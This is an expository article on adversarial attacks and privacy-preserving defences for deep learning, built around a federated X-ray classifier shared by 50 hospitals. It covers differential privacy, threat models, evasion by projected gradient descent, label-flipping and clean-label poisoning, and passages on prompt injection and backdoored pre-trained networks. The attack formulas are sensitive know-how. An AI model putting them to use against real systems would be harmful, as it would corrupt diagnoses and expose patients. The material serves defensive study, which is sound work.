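# Adversarial attacks on deep learning, and defences that combine robustness with privacy in centralised and federated training

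## How deep networks are trained, and what robustness and privacy mean

An adversarial attack on a deep-learning system is a deliberate attempt to make it err or to extract information from it. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, which learn a task from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. The examples often describe real people, such as patients or phone owners. An attacker can attack a network through the inputs it receives in use, the data it learns from and, where several computers train it together, the messages they exchange.

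Robustness means that the network keeps working correctly under manipulation. Privacy means that someone who sees the network, or the messages exchanged in training, learns little about any one record or contributor. Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues observed in *Augment then Smooth* (2023) that researchers and practitioners still mostly address such goals one at a time, though society may expect all of them together.

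The running example is a group of n = 50 hospitals, called clients, that want to train an image classifier to detect a disease in X-rays. Each holds m = 10,000 labelled records, for a total of 500,000. Up to f = 5 of the hospitals may be corrupted, meaning that an insider or an intruder decides what they contribute. *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025), from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), classes such a group as "cross-silo" because it consists of a few organisations that each hold a lot of data, rather than many phones that each hold a little.

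### Training a classifier

A classifier takes an input x, here an image, and returns a label. A deep network does this in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds offsets and applies a simple nonlinear function. The weights and offsets are the network's d parameters, written together as θ. There are often millions of them.

Training searches for parameters that minimise the average loss over all N training records. The loss penalises wrong or low-confidence answers, and is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

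Training minimises the loss by gradient descent. The gradient is a list of d numbers, one per parameter, each giving how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. The trainer moves all parameters a small step in the opposite direction: θ ← θ − ηg, where g is the gradient and η the step size. Computing g over 500,000 images for every step would be slow, so the trainer averages the gradients over a small random batch and repeats this many thousands of times. One pass through the data is called an epoch. The trained parameters accumulate small contributions from individual records, so they can carry traces of those records.

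### Federated averaging

In central training the hospitals send their records to one trainer, who runs gradient descent on the whole collection, whereas in federated learning the records stay where they are. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard method, federated averaging. At the start of each round, the server sends the current parameters to all clients or to a random selection. Each client runs gradient descent from those parameters on its own records and returns its new parameters or, equivalently, the difference from the old ones, which is its update. The server averages the clients' new parameters, weighting each client by its number of records, and starts the next round with the average. Every hospital in the example has a weight of 1/50.

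The designer chooses how much each client computes before it reports. At one extreme, called FedSGD, the client computes a single gradient over all its data, and the averaged result equals one ordinary step of gradient descent on the pooled records. At the other extreme, the client makes several passes over its data in small batches. With batches of 50 and five local epochs, a hospital would take 1,000 steps per round.

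Training for longer on each client between averaging rounds can reduce communication. McMahan and colleagues split a standard set of handwritten digits across 100 clients and counted the rounds needed to reach 99% accuracy. FedSGD needed 626 rounds, while training with five local epochs and batches of ten needed 20. When they sorted the digits so that most clients held only two of the ten, FedSGD needed 483 rounds and the same local training needed 229. Some other settings with local training did worse than FedSGD. On a text model, very long local training made progress stall or reverse. Each client's model drifts towards the best model for its own data, and the average of such models is not necessarily good. Results for hospitals with different scanners and patients are likely to be closer to the sorted case.

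The two arrangements expose different things to different people.

| Observer | Central training | Federated averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer or server | All 500,000 records, every gradient, every version of the model | Every hospital's update in every round, every version of the model, no records |
| A hospital | Its own records, and the finished model if the trainer shares it | Its own records, and the shared model at the start of each round |
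| Outside user | The finished model, or only its predictions | The finished model, or only its predictions |

Researchers usually assume that the federated server is honest but curious, meaning that it follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages.

### Three senses of robustness

Robustness to altered inputs is a property of a trained network. Wu and colleagues define the attack a network must withstand as a changed input x′ that is less than a set distance r from the original x and has the same meaning, but that the network misclassifies. A certificate of robustness is a proof that no such x′ exists.

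Robustness to altered training data is a property of the training procedure. In the centralised version, five corrupted hospitals control 50,000 records, a tenth of the collection, and can relabel or alter them freely. The procedure is robust if the model still predicts well on clean images and contains no hidden behaviour that the attacker planted. The attacker is constrained here because the trainer can inspect the data before using it and computes the gradients honestly.

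A corrupted client in the federated version is not bound by that constraint, because it can return any d numbers without training on anything. Lyu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning*, point out that a single such client can move a plain average anywhere. If the other 49 hospitals' updates sum to s and the attacker wants the average to be v, it sends 50v − s. Robustness to corrupted clients is therefore a property of the protocol, especially of the rule the server uses to combine updates, which is why robust aggregation rules replace the plain average.

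None of these properties implies another. A certificate shows that a prediction is stable around x, but a network trained on poisoned data can make the same wrong prediction everywhere in that region. Even if a server discards every malicious update, the resulting network can still misclassify an image when a few pixels are altered.

### Differential privacy

For privacy there is one dominant formal definition. Call two datasets D and D′ neighbours if one is the other plus a single record. A randomised training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

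Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Whatever the observer sees, it was nearly as likely without the record. Smaller ε means closer probabilities and stronger privacy.

The term δ allows for rare failures. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) explain in *How to DP-fy ML* how small it must be by describing a worst case, in which an algorithm exposes each record outright with probability δ and still satisfies the definition. The expected number of exposed records is then δN, so δ should be well below 1/N. For the hospitals, 1/N is 2 × 10⁻⁶. In the worst case, a δ of 10⁻⁵ would mean five exposed patients on average, and a δ of 10⁻⁷ would mean 0.05.

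Suppose an attacker wants to guess whether a certain patient's X-ray was in the training set. Under differential privacy with parameter ε, participation changes the odds of a correct guess by a factor of at most e^ε, according to *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022). If the attacker initially believes with probability p that the X-ray was included, the formula in *Interpreting Epsilon of Differential Privacy in Terms of Advantage in Guessing* (2019) caps the probability afterwards at 1/(1 + e^(−ε)(1 − p)/p).

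Differential privacy can equivalently be described as a limit on statistical tests. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) states that any test for the record's presence must have either many false alarms or many misses. For a false-alarm rate a and a miss rate b, *The Symmetric alpha-Stable Privacy Mechanism* (2023) gives Wasserman and Zhou's conditions as a + e^ε·b ≥ 1 and e^ε·a + b ≥ 1. The figures below follow from these formulas with δ = 0.

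| Worst case for the patient | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor on the attacker's odds | 2.7 | 2,981 |
| An even guess rises to | 73% | 99.97% |
| A 1% suspicion rises to | 2.7% | 97% |
| Members detected at a 0.1% false-alarm rate | 0.27% | 99.97% |

The attacker stays in real doubt at ε = 1, but at ε = 8 the formula alone rules out almost nothing. The definition permits more leakage when the attacker already knows that the patient took part and wants to learn what the record contains. Changing a record is equivalent to removing it and adding another, so the factor can reach e^(2ε), or 7.4 at ε = 1. Some papers define neighbours as datasets that differ by one such exchange, which makes their guarantee roughly twice as strong as the one used here for the same ε.

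People accept an ε as high as 8 mainly for the sake of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, the best private model that Ponomareva and colleagues knew of in 2023 reached 32.4% at ε = 8 without extra data, while the same network without privacy reached 76.8%. They call ε up to 1 strong and up to 10 reasonable for many applications, and regard anything higher as insufficient evidence of anonymity without further tests. Their defence of the middle tier is partly empirical. The attacker in the definition already knows that the dataset is either D or D′ and only has to determine which, whereas someone trying to reconstruct an unknown X-ray has much more to find out. This argument is fair for reconstruction but weaker for membership. In *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) instead have the data holder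 first decide how far an attacker's odds may rise, then derive ε from that limit.

### Whose data, and who adds the noise

The meaning of ε depends on what counts as a "record". Item-level DP hides one X-ray, while user-level DP hides everything one client contributes, which here is a hospital's 10,000 records. A patient with several images falls between the two. An item-level (ε, δ) guarantee extends to k records but weakens to (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ). For a patient with four X-rays, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁷ become ε = 4 and δ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵, and this δ is too large for a dataset of 500,000 records. For a whole hospital, the conversion gives ε = 10,000, which is no protection, so user-level DP needs its own mechanism.

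Forms of DP also differ in whom the contributors must trust. In central DP, a trusted server sees the raw data or updates and adds noise before releasing anything. In local DP, clients add noise before sending anything, so they need not trust the server, but the total noise is larger. If one unit of noise on the total would be enough, 50 hospitals that each add one unit produce about seven units (√50) on the sum. Distributed DP avoids most of this extra noise. Each client adds only about 1/√50 of a unit, and secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, ensures that the server sees only the sum.

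The two choices can be made independently. For example, a hospital can act as the trusted party for its own patients and send the server only updates that satisfy item-level DP. This protects each patient from the server but does not hide facts about the hospital as a whole.

### DP-SGD, line by line

DP-SGD is the standard way to train a network with differential privacy. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) developed it for deep networks from earlier work on simpler models. For a central trainer with the hospitals' N = 500,000 records and an intended batch size B of 5,000, DP-SGD runs as follows.

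1. Start from random parameters θ.
2. Draw a batch by including each record independently with probability q = B/N, here 1%. The batch size therefore varies.
3. Compute the gradient gᵢ of the loss for each record in the batch separately.
4. Clip each gradient to length C at most, by dividing it by max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C). With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1 and one of length 0.4 stays as it is.
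5. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each of the d coordinates, and divide by B.
6. Move θ a step against this noisy average, and return to line 2.
7. After T steps, publish θ together with the total (ε, δ).

Clipping is necessary because the gradient of a deep network has no natural upper limit, so one unusual X-ray could otherwise dominate a step. After line 4, adding or removing a record shifts the sum by at most C, and noise proportional to C can mask a shift of that size. Clipping has to come before summing because one record could still determine the direction of a clipped average.

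The noise distorts the average gradient more in larger networks. At σ = 4, each coordinate of the average carries noise of only 0.0008C, but over a million parameters the noise adds up to a vector of length about 0.8C, while the true average of the clipped gradients has length at most C. Larger batches reduce the noise, because line 5 divides it by B.

Each training step reveals a little more about the records, so the trainer has to track the total privacy loss. Two facts keep this total down. A given record is absent from 99% of the steps and an observer cannot tell which, so each step adds only about a hundredth of the loss it would if the record always took part. The losses also partly cancel, and Abadi and colleagues' accounting method uses this to show that, for suitable settings, the total ε grows with q√T rather than with T. At q = 1%, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, they obtained ε = 1.26 after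 10,000 steps, where the best earlier theorem gave 9.34. With four times as many steps, ε roughly doubled to 2.55. The hospitals would need a smaller δ, so their ε would be somewhat higher.

The privacy gain from sampling depends on drawing batches as line 2 specifies. Most software instead shuffles the data and splits it into fixed batches. Abadi and colleagues did this too, for efficiency, while assuming independent sampling in their analysis. Ponomareva and colleagues describe shuffling the data while assuming independent sampling as common and inaccurate, because the best proven bounds for shuffling are weaker. Judging a published ε therefore requires knowing how the batches were drawn.

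No later computation on the noisy gradients from line 5 can weaken their privacy guarantee, so the guarantee covers every intermediate version of the model as well as the final one.

For user-level DP in federated averaging, the server clips each client's whole update instead of each record's gradient and adds noise to the sum. Ponomareva and colleagues present this variant as DP-FedAvg. With only 50 hospitals, the server divides the noise by 50 rather than 5,000, so the average carries a hundred times as much noise relative to the clipping bound C. If every hospital joins every round, there is also no privacy gain from sampling clients.

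### Why keeping data at the hospital is not a privacy guarantee

Federated averaging removes one large risk, because no single store holds half a million patients' images, but it does not limit what the updates reveal. In their original paper, McMahan and colleagues gave the example of a text model whose input is the list of words that occur in a text. The non-zero entries of a client's gradient then show exactly which words the user typed. They thought a dense image model would be harder to attack, though still vulnerable, and named differential privacy as a way to get stronger guarantees.

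Later work supported the warning, with qualifications. In gradient inversion, a curious server searches for images that would have produced the update it received. *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a systematic study of these attacks, found them fragile under realistic conditions. They worked best when a client sent a single exact gradient, as in FedSGD, and weakened as the number of local steps grew. They also worked only early in training, and simple processing of the update, such as rounding its numbers, was an effective defence. A hospital that takes 1,000 local steps per round is therefore much harder to attack this way than one that takes a single step. But this finding concerns the attacks of 2024 and does not limit what later ones might achieve, whereas the inequality of differential privacy holds against any method.

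Personal information can also leak through the model itself. The UK Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) advises organisations to consider both attackers who see a single client's update and those who watch the model change over time. It also warns that federated learning does not prevent personal information from leaking through the output. The AEPD cautions against treating either the exchanged data or the resulting model as anonymous. Noise that the server adds after averaging protects patients from people who can inspect the model, but not from the server, which has already received every hospital's update unprotected.

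## Describing the attacker: a classification of attacks

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows, controls and can observe. The designer should write it before choosing a defence, because a defence can only be shown to work against a particular attacker. For example, the hospitals must decide whom they need protection from before they can tell whether it is enough for the server to add noise after averaging.

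A useful threat model also lists what it leaves out. *MedHE* (2025), a proposal for encrypted federated learning in healthcare, assumes an honest-but-curious server and an eavesdropper who can read all network traffic. It excludes clients that send poisoned updates, attackers who alter messages in transit, and attacks that exploit timing or power consumption. A group that expects up to five corrupted hospitals can tell from this list that it needs additional defences.

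### The NIST taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a vocabulary for such statements. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. It treats predictive models, such as the hospitals' classifier, separately from generative models, which produce text, images or other content.

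For predictive models, they distinguish three goals. An availability attack stops people from using the system, for instance by poisoning the training data until the model is useless. An integrity attack makes the model give the answers the attacker wants, such as "healthy" for a particular patient. A privacy attack extracts information about the training data or about the model itself, which may be a trade secret. The same technique can serve several goals, so model poisoning appears under both availability and integrity.

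An attack's stage is either training, when poisoning takes place, or deployment, when evasion does. Vassilev and colleagues cover privacy attacks only on the deployed model, so their index has no entry for gradient inversion, which happens during training. Because gradient inversion is a central concern in federated learning, anyone who uses the taxonomy as a checklist for a federated system has to add it. The index also gives each attack an identifier for use in security documents, but since June 2025 NIST's page for the taxonomy has carried a notice of an error on the index's first page.

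The attacker may control the training data, the model, the inputs it receives in use or the source code, or may only be able to query the model. Vassilev and colleagues list "label limit" as a sixth capability, though it is a restriction, meaning that the attacker cannot control the training labels. For example, an intruder might alter X-rays in a hospital's archive while radiologists elsewhere assign the labels. Backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and later inputs, because the attacker must plant a trigger in the training data and then include it in an input.

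A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can only send queries. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the parameters but not the training data. Black-box attacks are the most realistic, while white-box attacks are used mainly to test the worst case. Keeping a model secret offers limited protection, because recent black-box evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

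Real attackers may not need sophisticated methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing websites. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing an optimal change. A threat model should therefore cover crude manipulation as well as the strongest known attack.

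Attackers of generative models can have a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting the model to produce content that its developer has tried to block. In direct prompt injection, the user types instructions that override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page or document that the model later reads, and the victim is often the user. Both work because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The hospitals can ignore these attacks because their classifier takes no instructions.

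Developers often start from a network that someone else has trained. This exposes them to supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker can publish a network that contains a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which such backdoors survived further training by the downstream user.

### Attackers in a federated system

Federated learning involves more people in training. The attacker may be a client, a group of clients, the server, an eavesdropper on the network or a user of the finished model. Lyu and colleagues call the clients and the server insiders and the others outsiders, and consider insiders generally more dangerous. Every client receives the model's parameters, so a corrupted hospital can use its own computers to prepare an evasion attack without sending queries that someone might notice. Lyu and colleagues add that most attacks by clients on other clients' privacy require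 participation in many rounds and plenty of computing power. A hospital is more likely than a phone to meet both conditions.

What an attacker can observe also depends on the defences in place. In *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026), for example, secure aggregation lets the curious server see only the combined update.

*Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) also includes dishonesty before training begins, such as a client exaggerating its data or computing resources in order to be selected. In federated averaging, such a lie could increase the client's influence, because the server weights each client by the number of records it reports. If one of the 50 hospitals claimed 490,000 records instead of 10,000, it would receive half the total weight.

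Clients can gain more by colluding, even under secure aggregation. If five of 50 hospitals give the server their own updates, it can subtract them from the total and learn the sum of the other 45. If 49 did so, the server would learn the last hospital's exact update. *VFEFL* (2025), a scheme designed to protect against a curious server and malicious clients that may collude, requires at least two honest clients.

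Designers sometimes cite regulation to justify their trust assumptions, but they reach opposite conclusions about clients. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) assumes in its main threat model that clients may collude but the server does not, because large, regulated organisations tend to run the servers while clients may be anonymous individuals. *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) assumes that all clients are honest, because they are organisations subject to privacy rules and have little incentive to misbehave. Both arguments depend on an organisation's motives, so they are weaker for the hospitals, where the attacker may be an intruder or a single employee.

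### Servers that watch and servers that alter the model

An honest-but-curious (passive) server only observes, while a malicious (active) one can first change the model so that the updates reveal more. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether the server can modify the model's weights and biases before sending them to clients. In both cases, the server sees only the gradients that clients return.

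A threat model needs to limit what even a malicious server can do. *No More Guessing* (2026) lets the server change parameters but not add or rewire layers, and assumes that clients load whatever they receive without checking it. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) excludes malicious servers, partly because earlier work found that their changes leave anomalies that clients can detect in the model or its gradients. Detectability is a reasonable ground for treating these servers separately, but it protects only clients that check for such anomalies.

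The choice of architecture is harder to classify. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), the server does not interfere with the clients' training, but it prescribes a network with trainable positional embeddings, parameters that encode where each patch of an image belongs. These embeddings make the clients' images easier to reconstruct. The paper still calls the server honest-but-curious because servers normally choose the architecture and this architecture performs well. The harm to a patient is the same however the server is classified, so the hospitals' threat model should specify who approves the architecture.

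A server can also send different versions of the model to different clients in the same round. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, explain that differences in the clients' updates can reveal private data despite secure aggregation. They recommend checking that all clients have received the same model. The hospitals could do this by comparing short digital fingerprints of their copies, but the check would miss a harmful model sent to everyone.

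### Where the classifications disagree

The most confusing term is "Byzantine", which comes from a problem in distributed computing about generals who must agree on a plan although some may be traitors. Lyu and colleagues apply it to one kind of untargeted poisoning, in which clients upload arbitrary gradients to make the whole model fail. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues use it more broadly, to include backdoors and Sybil attacks (in which one attacker registers many fake clients). A "Byzantine-robust" defence may therefore offer no tested protection against backdoors. Lyu and colleagues noted in 2020 that this was true of most existing robust aggregation rules. Here, a "corrupted client" means one that may send anything, for any purpose.

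Some disagreements about how to classify attacks affect what a defender would test. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues classify evasion as an outsider attack, though they also cite research on evasion by participants. They place membership inference after training, whereas Lyu and colleagues describe clients who carry it out during training, sometimes by sending manipulated updates. A hospital group that followed the 2025 tables literally would test only the finished model, and only against evasion by outsiders.

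The labels for an attacker's knowledge are also inconsistent. A hospital that has the current model parameters but not the other hospitals' data is a grey-box attacker by NIST's definition, while Lyu and colleagues call its access to the model white-box. Li and colleagues define the terms by which version of the model the attacker can inspect, and regard grey-box as the most general federated setting. Listing what the attacker has is clearer than using these labels.

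Li and colleagues also reject the distinction between passive and active attackers, which Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues use to sort privacy attacks. They argue that the distinction describes the phase rather than the attacker, because clients can change their updates during training but can only use the application afterwards. This argument is less convincing for the server, which can choose to watch or interfere within the same round.

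Other differences are mostly in naming. NIST calls poisoning that makes a model wrong everywhere an availability attack, while Lyu and colleagues say it compromises integrity. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues add free-riding, in which a client takes the model without contributing, and disruptions such as jamming and dropout. They acknowledge that dropout is usually not deliberate, but an attacker could time a withdrawal to do damage.

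The following table combines these schemes and uses NIST's goals.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it breaks | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Control of an input, plus queries or the model | Integrity | Both |
| Untargeted data poisoning | Control of some training records | Availability | Both |
| Targeted data poisoning | Control of some training records | Integrity for chosen inputs | Both |
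| Backdoor | Control of training data or updates, and of later inputs | Integrity when the trigger is present | Both |
| Model poisoning by clients | Control of one or more clients' updates | Availability or integrity | Federated |
| Supply-chain poisoning | Control of a pre-trained model or training code | Availability or integrity | Both |
| Sybil attack | Ability to register fake clients | Availability or integrity, by amplifying poisoning | Federated |
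| Free-riding | A place among the clients | Fairness, and sometimes accuracy | Federated |
| Jamming or deliberate dropout | Control of a network link or a client | Availability | Federated |
| Energy-latency attack | Queries that are costly to process | Availability | Both |
| Prompt injection | Control of text that a generative model reads | Availability, integrity, privacy or limits on misuse | Both |
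| Membership inference | A candidate record, plus predictions, the model or updates | Privacy of one record | Both |
| Property inference | The model, its predictions or updates, usually with similar data | Privacy of a group | Both |
| Reconstruction from the model | The model or its predictions | Privacy of training data | Both |
| Gradient inversion | A client's update | Privacy of that client's records | Federated |
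| Altered or inconsistent models | Control of what the server sends | Privacy of clients' records | Federated |
| Eavesdropping | Access to unprotected traffic | Privacy | Both, if records or updates travel |
| Model extraction | Queries | Confidentiality of the model | Both |

### A threat model for the hospitals

The 50 hospitals want an accurate classifier and confidentiality for each patient. Their threat model for federated training could read as follows.

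| Attacker | Wants | Knows | Controls | Observes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 corrupted hospitals, acting together | To make the classifier miss disease, always or on marked images; to identify other hospitals' patients | The protocol, all defences and their own 50,000 records | Their records, labels, updates and reported record counts | The shared model in every round |
| Server | To learn about patients | The protocol, all defences and public X-ray collections | Nothing beyond its prescribed tasks | Whatever the hospitals send it |
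| Eavesdropper | To learn about patients | The protocol | Nothing | All network traffic |
| Outside user | To cause a wrong diagnosis; to learn whether a patient's X-ray was in the training set | All defences and, in the worst case, the parameters | The images it submits | Predictions and their probabilities |

The hospitals also list what they exclude. They assume that no more than five of them are corrupted, that the server does not alter the model, and that nobody exploits timing or power consumption. They start from random parameters to avoid a poisoned pre-trained network, but they trust the training software. They protect individual patients but not facts about a whole hospital, such as the share of its patients with the disease. This last exclusion matters because several papers, as reported by Vassilev and colleagues, found that differential privacy did not prevent property inference,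 which reveals such facts.

In central training, the hospitals would have to trust the trainer fully or keep the data encrypted during training.

In federated training, the hospitals still have to decide how far to trust the server. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a standard survey, treats protection with a trusted server and protection when the server is not fully trusted as separate problems.

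*Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) assumes that the hospitals trust the server completely. If a public health agency runs such a server, it can read and compare all 50 updates, apply a robust aggregation rule that limits the influence of five outliers, and add privacy noise once, before it releases the result. The amount of noise depends on how much one patient's record can change the rule's output. The noise protects patients from the corrupted hospitals and outside users, and encrypted connections protect the updates from the eavesdropper. However, an intruder at the agency could read every hospital's unprotected updates.

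If the hospitals regard the server as honest but curious, they can no longer send it readable updates. They can use distributed DP, which combines secure aggregation with a share of the noise from each hospital. The five corrupted hospitals may leave out their shares, so the other 45 must supply the full amount. Each adds 1/√45 of a unit instead of 1/√50, or about 5% more. Robustness against corrupted clients suffers more, because the server cannot see individual updates to compare them. Lyu and colleagues warn that such cryptographic protection lets malicious clients plant backdoors undetected. This design needs a way to check hidden updates, such as a cryptographic proof that each one stays within an agreed length.

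Alternatively, the hospitals could use local DP without secure aggregation. The server could still compare updates and limit outliers, but the larger total noise would reduce accuracy and make corrupted updates harder to recognise.

If the hospitals later decided that the server might alter the model, secure aggregation alone would not be enough, because the server could send them tailored versions that make one hospital's update dominate the sum. The noise shares would still mask that update as long as the aggregation protocol itself remained secure, because the honest hospitals add their shares whatever model they receive.

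## How attacks corrupt a model's predictions

### Evasion

An outside user who controls only the submitted image can often make an accurate classifier err. Take an image x with correct label y, and a trained network with parameters θ. The attacker looks for a change δ that makes the loss L as large as possible without altering any pixel value by more than r:

maximise L(θ; x + δ, y) subject to −r ≤ δⱼ ≤ r for every pixel value j.

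If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a common choice of r is 8/255, or about 0.03, and a change that small is hard to see. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as "healthy", instead minimises the loss for that label.

A linear classifier shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose it computes a score by multiplying 1,000 input values by 1,000 weights, each either 0.01 or −0.01, and adding up the results. The attacker raises every input with a positive weight by 0.03 and lowers every input with a negative weight by 0.03. Each change shifts the score by only 0.0003, but all the shifts are in the same direction, so they add up to 0.3. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.01. The attacker's advantage grows with the number of inputs, and an X-ray has far more than 1,000 pixels.

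A deep network is not linear, but over a very short distance its loss almost is. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image then plays the part of the weights. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, follows this gradient in small steps. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the update in essentially this form:

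δ ← proj(δ + α · sign(∇L(θ; x + δ, y))).

The attacker starts from a random δ within the limit. Each step moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection "proj" pulls back any value that has moved further than r from the original. With α = 2/255 and ten steps, a pixel could move by 20/255 without the projection. The attacker recomputes the gradient at every step because the gradient changes with the image. An older, weaker attack takes a single large step, treating the network as if it were linear.

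PGD needs the model's parameters, which an outside user may not have. That user can instead train a substitute network on similar images, attack it and submit the resulting images to the real classifier. Adversarial images often transfer between networks in this way, though the reason is still an open question according to *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies clients that each keep a personalised version of a shared model, and derives an upper limit on how far an attacked image's loss can differ between the attacker's version and the victim's. The limit is tighter when the two clients have similar proportions of each label. A hospital with a personalised model would therefore be most exposed to attacks from one with a similar share of diseased patients. If all 50 hospitals use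 the same model, a corrupted hospital does not need transfer because it already has the victims' parameters.

An attacker can also work from the classifier's outputs alone, by submitting slightly different images and keeping the changes that lower its confidence in the correct label. Square Attack, for example, tries changing randomly placed squares of pixels. The hospitals could limit the number of queries per user, but this would not stop an attack prepared on a substitute model.

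### Adversarial training

The basic defence is to train the network on attacked images. Adversarial training replaces the ordinary loss with the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ; x + δ, y) ].

For each batch, the trainer uses PGD to alter every image in a way that increases the network's error, then takes an ordinary training step on the altered images with their correct labels. The attack has to be repeated throughout training because each step changes the network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

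RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks how well such defences work. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with r = 8/255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images a network still classifies correctly under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes Square Attack and improved versions of PGD.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
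|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Early PGD-based adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Leading entry (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The leading entry is Bartoldson and colleagues' best model, which *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists first. Part of its lead over the 2018 model comes from using a larger network and 300 million additional synthetic training images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives a higher top figure of 75.28% for a modified version of the same network, but RobustBench ranks that version second because a stronger attack reduced its score to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is only 42.66%.

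Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared robust models with published results for conventionally trained networks. When the architectures matched exactly, the robust models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 points less on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet the average loss was 8.5 points, even though r was only 4/255. For the hospitals, such a loss would mean more wrong diagnoses every day in exchange for resistance to an attack that may be rare.

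Larger networks and more data will not close the gap by themselves. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on datasets of different sizes and quality, then extrapolated from the results. They predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, and that reaching this level with existing methods would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. In a small study, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked images, because the attack had changed roughly a tenth of the pictures so much that their labels no longer fitted. The benchmark therefore somewhat exaggerates how far networks fall short of people. Because attacks of this size can change what an image shows, the hospitals cannot simply copy r = 8/255. A faint shadow on an X-ray may differ from its surroundings by less than that, in which case an attack could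 remove the disease from the image and no classifier could be expected to find it.

A robust accuracy of 73.71% applies only to the kind of change that AutoAttack makes. It does not measure robustness to cropping or blurring, and a stronger attack may lower it, as happened with the modified network.

### Poisoned training data

A corrupted hospital can attack a classifier through its training data. In label flipping, the attacker changes the images' labels but leaves the images alone. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) describes two versions. The fixed version numbers the classes and swaps the first with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. With two classes, this changes every "diseased" label to "healthy" and the reverse. In the adaptive version, the attacker trains its own model and gives each image the label to which that model assigns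 the lowest probability.

If all five corrupted hospitals flip all their labels, nine out of ten training images of any common kind still have the correct label, so a network that follows the majority will usually answer correctly. The attacker does more damage by targeting a few cases. Suppose each hospital has 20 X-rays of a rare form of the disease, so the 45 honest hospitals contribute 900. If each corrupted hospital replaces 200 of its records with similar images labelled "healthy", the 1,000 false examples outnumber the true ones. This alters only 0.2% of the collection, and overall accuracy would hardly change.

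Clean-label poisoning works even when the attacker cannot touch the labels. The attacker picks a target image t, such as a certain patient's X-ray that shows the disease, and a base image b that is plainly healthy. It then searches for an image x that minimises

‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where φ(x) is the list of numbers that the network computes for x just before its final layer, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The second term keeps x looking like the healthy image, so an honest radiologist labels it "healthy". The first makes x resemble the diseased image inside the network. A network that learns to call x healthy is then likely to call t healthy too, although nobody has altered t. The attacker needs a good approximation of φ, which a corrupted hospital can take from the shared model. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, consider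 these attacks hard to notice but unfeasible where clients' data differ greatly.

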